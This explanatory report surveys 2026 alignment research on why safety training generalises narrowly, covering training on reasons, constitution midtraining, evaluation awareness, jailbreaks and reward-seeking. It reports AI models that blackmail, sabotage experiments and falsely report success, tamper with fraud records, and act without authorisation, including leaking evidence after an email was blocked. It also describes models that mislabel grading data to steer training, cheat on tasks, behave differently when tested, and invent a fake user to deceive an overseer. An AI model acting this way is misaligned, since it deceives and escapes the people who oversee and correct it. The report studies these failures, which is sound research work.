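The researchers concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a tendency left over from pretraining that Anthropic's later training had failed to remove, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the safety data used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. A scenario in which an agent reads a company's email and learns it will be replaced was unlike that data, and the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites other work in which models reverted to tendencies from pretraining after further training.

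In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This is some evidence that safety training tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character.

A simple change to the training data narrowed part of the gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to training conversations that contained harmful requests. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tools were no use for the task. Adding these conversations to the RL mixture still reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests somewhat faster than using plain chats alone.

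### Examples with and without reasons

The main experiments used three honeypots, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios much like the test. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of them, and used about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. This training cut the rate only to 15%. Choosing responses with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's RL worked even worse, probably because that model was a poor judge of such situations.

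The researchers then added an instruction while generating the responses and deleted it before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The model still resisted the temptation in its responses, but it also discussed its ethical obligations. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

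| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declines and discusses ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons may not account for all of the drop from 15% to 3%. In one published response, the model also planned to document the problem, state its objection and use proper channels. The better examples therefore showed a legitimate alternative as well as a reason. Coding agents cheated much less when they had such an alternative. The researchers did not compare responses that differed only in whether they gave reasons.

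### Advice instead of action

The most efficient training data, the "difficult advice" dataset, was also the least like the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

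Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on the conversations also did better on an automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

To make the data, Claude wrote a user's question based on part of Anthropic's constitution and revised it. Claude then answered the question, having been told to follow the constitution, and rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant passage. When the researchers skipped revising the question, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. When they skipped rewriting the answer, it was 19%, barely better than with no training. Conversations about ethics were evidently not enough by themselves, and a developer who copied the idea with mediocre answers might gain very little.

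### How training on the test hides faults

Training on test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misalignment in held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky. Before the training, the developer could tell from the 22% honeypot rate that there was a wider problem. Afterwards, the rate was too low to give much warning, though the wider problem remained.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence because it had practised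 on similar cases, so the later models' scores mean more.

A model can also pass a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of test awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

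Knowing that it is being tested can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment that added a line telling the model that the task measured agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who measured only the 7% rate would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on that task.

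### Teaching the constitution through documents

If the fault came from pretraining, training on similar text might correct it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write synthetic documents that resembled what a model reads in pretraining. Some were blog posts or podcast transcripts that discussed Anthropic's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved well. The researchers trained a base model on these documents before giving it ordinary chat training.

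After training on a large set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories among them were not written to target blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described how the AI character reached its decisions, and many were about undramatic situations, such as a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would work.

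The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, so learning it seemed to affect their behaviour as well as their ability to recite it. The link was incomplete, because models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

To see whether the benefit lasted, the researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through RL. One had received only generic training. The other three had also trained on the constitution documents, and two of those had trained on carefully written chat examples as well. The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others throughout RL.

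This was a mild test of durability, since the RL rewarded harmless behaviour. He et al., by contrast, retrained their patched models on new examples of the original fault. Kutasov et al. say their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. They also worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and their tests cover only some of the ways an agent could cause harm.

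### Identical examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how documents affect what a model learns from examples. A model specification, or spec, is a document, such as Anthropic's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. Midtraining here is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers generated many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, trained the base model on them, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that show the desired behaviour.

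In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things or just the taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained two copies of the same small Llama model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on identical cheese conversations.

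The copies generalised differently to subjects that were not in the cheese data. One preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of what happened. Let *A* be a preference for affordable things and *B* a preference for American ones. Then

odds of *A* over *B* after the examples = [P(examples | *A*) / P(examples | *B*)] × odds before the examples.

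Both values predict the same choices of cheese, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the examples cannot change the odds. If the documents have made *A* nine times as likely as *B*, *A* stays nine times as likely no matter how many cheese examples follow. Training a neural network does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the examples did matter, since models trained only on the documents showed the value less strongly. But the formula explains why more examples of the same kind may not determine which lesson a model learns.

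Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents that could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned actions | Qwen3-32B, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
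| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, combining the documents and conversations worked far better than using either alone. On Qwen3-32B, conversations with reasoning did fairly well by themselves, and with enough of them the documents no longer gave an advantage. Both methods then approached zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. The researchers also report that midtraining let them use 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, but that excludes the 41 million tokens of documents.

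### Rules against reasons

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about how to write the instructions themselves. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and try to explain the rules they keep. They worry that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of what it is. For example, if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject, even when this does the user no good, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself before it helps people, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

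The example is hypothetical, but emergent misalignment makes the general worry credible, because training on insecure code also affected answers unrelated to code. Some older evidence also suggests that a broad principle can work. *Specific versus general principles for constitutional AI* reports that the largest chat models it tested learned to be harmless from roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity.

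The constitution also gives the case for rules. They are predictable, violations are easier to spot, and it is harder to argue a model out of them. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when mistakes would do great harm, and they keep a few absolute limits. Their argument is therefore a reason to explain a firm prohibition on helping someone build a weapon, rather than drop it, and to avoid adding many rules for less serious matters.

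Li and colleagues compared rules with reasons using three specs that had the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third broke the rules into many detailed subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and all three had the same amount of training data.

Adding either subrules or explanations reduced misaligned actions. Explanations did more than subrules to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations. The gains from subrules give some support to developers who prefer detailed rules.

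### When the documents add little

OpenAI got much less from a similar idea. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks.

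On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three copies' average scores on tests of agents were indistinguishable. This may be because the documents made the subject of AI safety more prominent in the model without training it towards either good or bad behaviour.

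The exception was the blackmail test, where the copy trained on good behaviour did better. Anthropic's tests relied heavily on blackmail and similar scenarios, so its results may partly reflect that documents happen to work well on this type of test.

The experiments also differed in ways that favoured Anthropic's approach. OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of documents explaining a spec, and deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone had far less effect than training on documents and then on examples. OpenAI's result is good evidence that the effects of training on stories about AI alone do not last well through reasoning training, but OpenAI did not test the combination that worked best for Li and colleagues.

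*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study by Khursheed and colleagues (2026) that combined chat examples based on a constitution with synthetic documents. The study tried to limit the misalignment that can follow when developers train a model to help with every request. Adding the documents brought no improvement, and the models showed more conditional misalignment than those trained on the chat examples alone. This counts against the documents more than against teaching reasons, because the chat examples were also based on a constitution.

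Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association, such as one between cheese and affordability, more easily than they can override an old one. Their documents failed to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment, as the next section discusses. However, Jose and Stastny used far less data than a developer might, so a larger set of documents could work better.

OpenAI has had more success with a different kind of broad training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports gains on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside the training. That supports broad training in general, but RL scores what a model does, so it is less clear that reasons produced the gains.

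Most of the evidence for teaching reasons still comes from Anthropic. Its researchers ran the Claude experiments and helped run the tests on open models, and nearly all the evidence from released products comes from Claude models.

### Faults in newer models

The later Claude models score near-perfectly on blackmail tests, but they still misbehave in other situations. Lynch and colleagues searched for such misbehaviour in models from six companies. They used an automated auditor, a model that plays the people and software around an agent, and ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

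The case closest to dangerous help involved fraud by Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that left out the payment, and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Each request looked like routine office work, but the files contained enough information to recognise the fraud.

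DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 went too far the other way and used Marcus's laptop to warn the investors without permission.

In another scenario, an AI company asked an agent to run an experiment that the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, for example by replacing its data with zeros and reporting success. No Claude model secretly sabotaged it, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly without authorisation in 13 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in five.

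Claude models also acted on ethical objections in ways their instructions did not allow. In one simulation, Opus 4.5 found evidence that its company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Opus 4.5 then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies.

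The clearest measurements come from a task in which models graded transcripts of Claude refusing an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use examples with this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, the rate was 16.7%. A stricter definition of the label cut the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model often declined to give a label, which is far better than giving a false one.

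Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Developers increasingly use models to grade training data and safety tests, so a grader that adjusts its labels in this way could hide a fault from the people trying to fix it.

The experiments cannot establish whether training on reasons led Claude models to act on moral arguments. Anthropic has used this training for every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but the experiments did not include copies of the same models without it, and several models from other companies also interfered openly with the experiment. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline in such cases, so the Claude models were not simply following the reasons they had been taught.

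The counts also don't measure how often these faults occur in real use. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and the grading task used subjects that Claude models are especially likely to treat as moral issues. The sample is also small. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%.

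Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report and attributes it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Where narrow patches still make sense

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on examples that closely match a fault when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to using this method on blackmail, which they regard as one symptom of a much broader failure.

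A developer may not know at first which kind of problem it has. Testing the model in situations unlike the original failure can help it find out, if it keeps those tests out of the training data. If the fault appears only with one type of prompt, a few hundred corrected examples may be enough. If related faults appear elsewhere, the developer needs broader training and should judge it mainly by the tests that don't resemble the training data.

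## What the failures show about stated and learned objectives

The stated objective of the training is that the model should not help anyone cause serious harm. When related failures appear in many situations, a developer has to ask what the training taught the model. Some people think the continuing failures show that models never learned this objective, and instead learned something that produces the same behavior on the training examples. Others think models have learned most of the objective but apply it unevenly.

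### The argument from jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that models never acquired the rule against giving dangerous help. Inner misalignment means that training rewards the right behaviour, but the model learns a different objective that earns the same reward.

1. The rule against helping with serious harm is simple, and the text used in pretraining is full of examples of it.
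2. The training signal is correct. No grader marked instructions for making a nerve agent as a good answer.
3. The model can tell that the request is harmful, even while it complies.
4. Developers have had years, skilled researchers and strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, yet people still break new models within days of release.

The essay concludes that the models learned narrow patterns that produce refusals on the training examples, rather than the rule itself. It treats this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will easily pick up human values because those values are everywhere in their training data. If that view were right, such a simple rule should have been among the first things the models learned.

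The essay covers only plainly harmful requests, so disputes about borderline biology questions do not affect its argument. The GAO and Cisco tests support the premise that failures continue. The premise about the training signal omits that the same training also rewards models for following instructions. A grader who would never approve a nerve agent recipe may have approved thousands of answers that did exactly what a user asked in some unusual format.

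The weakest premise is that models recognise the harm. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks produced internal activity much like that of harmless requests, so some of those models may not have recognised the harm.

A jailbreak also proves only that at least one prompt gets past the rule. Suppose a model follows the rule on all but one in 10,000 disguised requests. An attacker whose software tries 20,000 independent requests has an 86% chance of finding a failure, but it would be odd to conclude from that failure that the model had not learned the rule.

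### What the replies add

One reader replied that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how imperfect it can be before it becomes dangerous. Another objected to treating the model as a single agent, arguing that a language model can write in the voice of many characters and that developers train one of them, the helpful assistant, to behave well. Some jailbreaks make the model write as a different character, so the assistant may have good values even when the model gives a harmful answer.

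The essay answers that users need the whole model to be safe. Alignment by default requires that it be easy both to give the assistant good values and to keep it in charge under pressure. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second and, in the author's view, weaker evidence against the first.

The same critic argued that many jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. The attacker invents circumstances in which answering would do no harm, and the model believes the implausible story. Answering would be reasonable if the story were true, so the trick works only on a model that has learned some moral reasoning. Another reader pointed out that other jailbreaks are strings of apparent nonsense, which cannot persuade a model of anything. Neither knew which kind was more common, though collections of real jailbreaks could settle it.

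The critic had also cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew that claim after rereading the paper. A third participant had already objected that the existence of a successful attack matters less than how hard it is to find, since locks are useful even though the right password opens them.

### Four rival explanations

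The failures could have other causes, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Where failures should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned two goals, and they conflict | Where refusing means disobeying some other instruction | Giving refusal more weight, at the cost of more wrongful refusals |
| The model applies the goal in too few situations | Where requests are unlike the training examples, even without a conflict | Examples from the missing situations |
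| The model does not recognise the harm | Where the harm is disguised | Better recognition, for example by assessing the request first |
| The model falls back on pretraining habits | Where safety data is thin, in forms common in pretraining text | Safety data for those settings, or training that changes the habits |

The idea of competing objectives explains why safety training often increases wrongful refusals, as it did in Claude Sonnet 5. But the two attacks that Jain and colleagues built on a conflict between objectives had very different success rates against the same model, so something else must also affect whether an attack succeeds.

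The best-supported explanation is that models apply the goal too narrowly. Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls on about half of the requests it had refused in chat. The requests had the same purpose, and the main difference was the setting. Anthropic also reduced misbehaviour in agents faster when it added tool descriptions to its safety conversations, as this explanation predicts.

A failure to recognise harm could explain the jailbreaks that Jain and colleagues examined, but it explains other failures poorly. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, some models opened with a warning and then gave the full content, so they had presumably detected something to warn about. Guo and colleagues also found that a model damaged by fine-tuning on harmless data still represented requests as harmful while answering them.

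Anthropic's diagnosis of its chat-only safety data supports the last explanation, at least for blackmail. So does the finding by Qi and colleagues that, once a harmful answer has begun, a refusal-trained model continues it much as the base model would. This explanation is compatible with the model applying the goal narrowly, because thin safety data explains where the trained behaviour stops and pretraining habits explain what the model does after that.

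These explanations weaken the essay's argument without refuting it. A model that learned to refuse only in chat would behave the same as one that learned the whole rule but applies it only in chat. The amount of training needed to extend the refusals is one clue to which of these a model learned. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a few examples restored lost refusals and a few hundred extended them to new harmful requests. A model that had learned only a list of forbidden questions should have needed far more examples.

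### When "objective" is more than a way of speaking

Saying a model has "the objective of refusing blunt questions in English" adds nothing to a list of the requests it refuses. In such cases, "learned objective" is only a convenient name for a pattern of behaviour. The term is more informative when it can be used to predict that the model's behaviour will follow a particular target when circumstances change.

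*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it could not seek reward because it had no concept of it. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking. For example, a coding model might consider cheating but solve the task honestly because it concludes that a grader would catch it, which is the behaviour the developer wanted but not for a reason the developer would want.

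Ordinary tests cannot detect that second case, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer do the same thing whenever the grader and developer agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

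They tested versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when the leadership wanted the opposite. It is reasonable to say that its learned objective differed from the stated one, because changing the supposed target changed its behaviour.

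The result is limited because OpenAI never released these versions and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had trained on any of the documents, so nearly all of the gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings, such as agent tasks, but not in others, such as ordinary chat. They did not test requests for dangerous help. In most of the failures in earlier sections, the model gave a user what they asked for, which does not require a hidden target.

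### Agreeing with an idea without generalising from it

Asking a model what it has learned can produce a misleading answer, as Jose and Stastny of Redwood Research show. They wanted to know whether documents could serve the same purpose as inoculation prompting, but in advance, so that a model would resist the side effects of later training that its developer did not control.

Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. One was a fictional magazine article set in 2035 about how the industry had come to welcome the practice. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on equal parts of these documents and ordinary text.

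The model appeared to accept the idea. It gave more favourable answers than the original model to direct questions about reward hacking, and it applied the idea more often in related tasks. It also stuck to the idea more often when a second model argued against it over several turns, and it judged examples of its own cheating more leniently.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems adapted from the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*. The prompt described two ways to cheat, and the models that learned to use them ended up cheating almost every time. The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated audit covering 101 scenarios. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules.

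Training on the documents was meant to make cheating harmless, but it made the side effects of cheating worse. The four runs that began with the documents ended with misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Chance alone would put the four highest scores in the document group less than 1% of the time (1 in 126).

Inoculation prompting, which supplied much the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. But one of the two inoculation prompts became unreliable when used on the model that had already been trained on, in effect, thousands of pages agreeing with it.

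Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning began. The documents alone raised the blackmail rate from about zero to about 90%, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The comparison is fairer without the blackmail test.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

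Learning to cheat still added about four times as much misalignment to the model that approved of cheating. When the researchers trained that model similarly on problems where the cheats did not work, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the cheating. The document-trained models learned to cheat sooner, but this probably did not give them more practice at it, because GRPO stops changing a model once all its attempts earn the same reward.

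Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that pretraining had already created. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 other documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. A model that was trained on those documents and then learned to cheat gave markedly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone. Training on documents could therefore shape how a model later generalised when there was no existing link to overcome.

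The study used one model and one set of problems, and trained only a small set of added weights. It also notes that a group at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in other models, so the method that worked here may not always work.

The gradient formula from the section on side effects suggests why a model's stated opinion can differ from its later behaviour. In that formula, how much learning to cheat affects other misconduct depends on how far the two share weights. Documents that praise cheating can train the model to write favourably about it without reducing that overlap. Answering a question about a rule is itself a behaviour, and the training may have changed only that behaviour. The same caution applies to the essay's premise that models "know" harmful requests are wrong, because a model's ability to explain a rule doesn't show that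 it will follow the rule.

### Why training may favour a broad trait

Training a model on one kind of cheating or bad advice can change its behavior broadly, even though a narrower lesson would fit the data equally well. One proposed reason is that the broad lesson requires a smaller change to the network.

A simple model illustrates this. Let the score of a harmful answer on the subject of the training data be

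score = *k* × *w*₀ + *w*₁,

where *w*₀ affects harmful answers on every subject and *w*₁ affects only this one. The constant *k* is the strength of the general weight's effect. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so *w*₀ moves *k* times as far as *w*₁. Suppose that both start at zero and the training data consists of bad medical advice, whose score has to rise by 6.

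| *k* | Change in *w*₀ | Change in *w*₁ | Rise on medical questions | Rise on all other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

A purely narrow solution would leave *w*₀ unchanged and raise *w*₁ by 6, a much larger change than either row requires. With *k* = 3, the odds of a harmful answer on unrelated subjects rise by a factor of *e*^5.4, or about 220. A probability of 0.01% becomes roughly 2%, even though no training example covered those subjects.

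Good examples on other subjects would push *w*₀ back down, leaving the learned behavior in *w*₁. This matches what Dubiński and colleagues saw when they mixed good data with bad, and it may help explain why refusal stays narrow. Refusal training includes harmless requests that counteract any general tendency to refuse, while data that causes emergent misalignment usually has no comparable examples.

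*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides suggestive evidence from real models. The researchers varied the training schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a solution that learned the task without the broad harm. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss, though a failed search on one dataset cannot prove that no such solution exists. Training also moved the network's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, as a shared weight would. The activity that each test question produced before this training helped predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards, so the spread of misalignment seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

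Other researchers doubt that there is a single stable effect to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature of emergent misalignment, and suggests that some of the observed behaviour comes from surface features of the data and the choice of test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) regards the cause as an open question, partly because researchers have tested their explanations in setups too different to compare directly. A general loss of ability can also look like misalignment on the usual test, so the paper's benchmark compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

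### Two readings of the stakes

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training chat models on human ratings, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards a model for a high score and does not teach it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

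Christiano's example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code in order to complete a task and then invented a second user to persuade the human in charge of the software that the code was acceptable.

Christiano (2026) made the same point in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Developers train agents "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to seek power or hide their tracks in pursuit of goals that are only correlated with reward. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these numbers subjective. By November his estimate for the coming year was closer to 10% than 1%, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports a figure of "something like a coin flip" over three years if companies develop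 AI as fast as they can.

On the milder reading, the gaps are ordinary errors of generalisation that shrink as developers find them and add better data. The best models now refuse nearly all blunt requests for dangerous help, and Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A person can therefore accept the milder reading of today's faults and still expect worse faults in future models.

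The two readings imply different effects of further training. Højmark and colleagues accept that it usually reduces ordinary mistakes about what the developer wanted. They expect it to work poorly against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences already gets full reward, which leaves training nothing to correct. In the o3 versions they tested, more reinforcement learning made the problem worse.

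Most failures to refuse look like ordinary gaps in training, because they cluster in unfamiliar settings and training on examples from those settings reduces them. Evidence for the more worrying possibility, that a model has learned a different objective from the stated one, comes mainly from agents that cheat on tasks, where reinforcement learning is heaviest and a score is most clearly at stake. Reducing failures to refuse is therefore only weak evidence that a model has learned the stated objective.

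Better test results over the next year or two would not settle the disagreement either, because Christiano too expects some improvement. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also warned in Toronto that models can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Some already do this in tests for reward-seeking. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.
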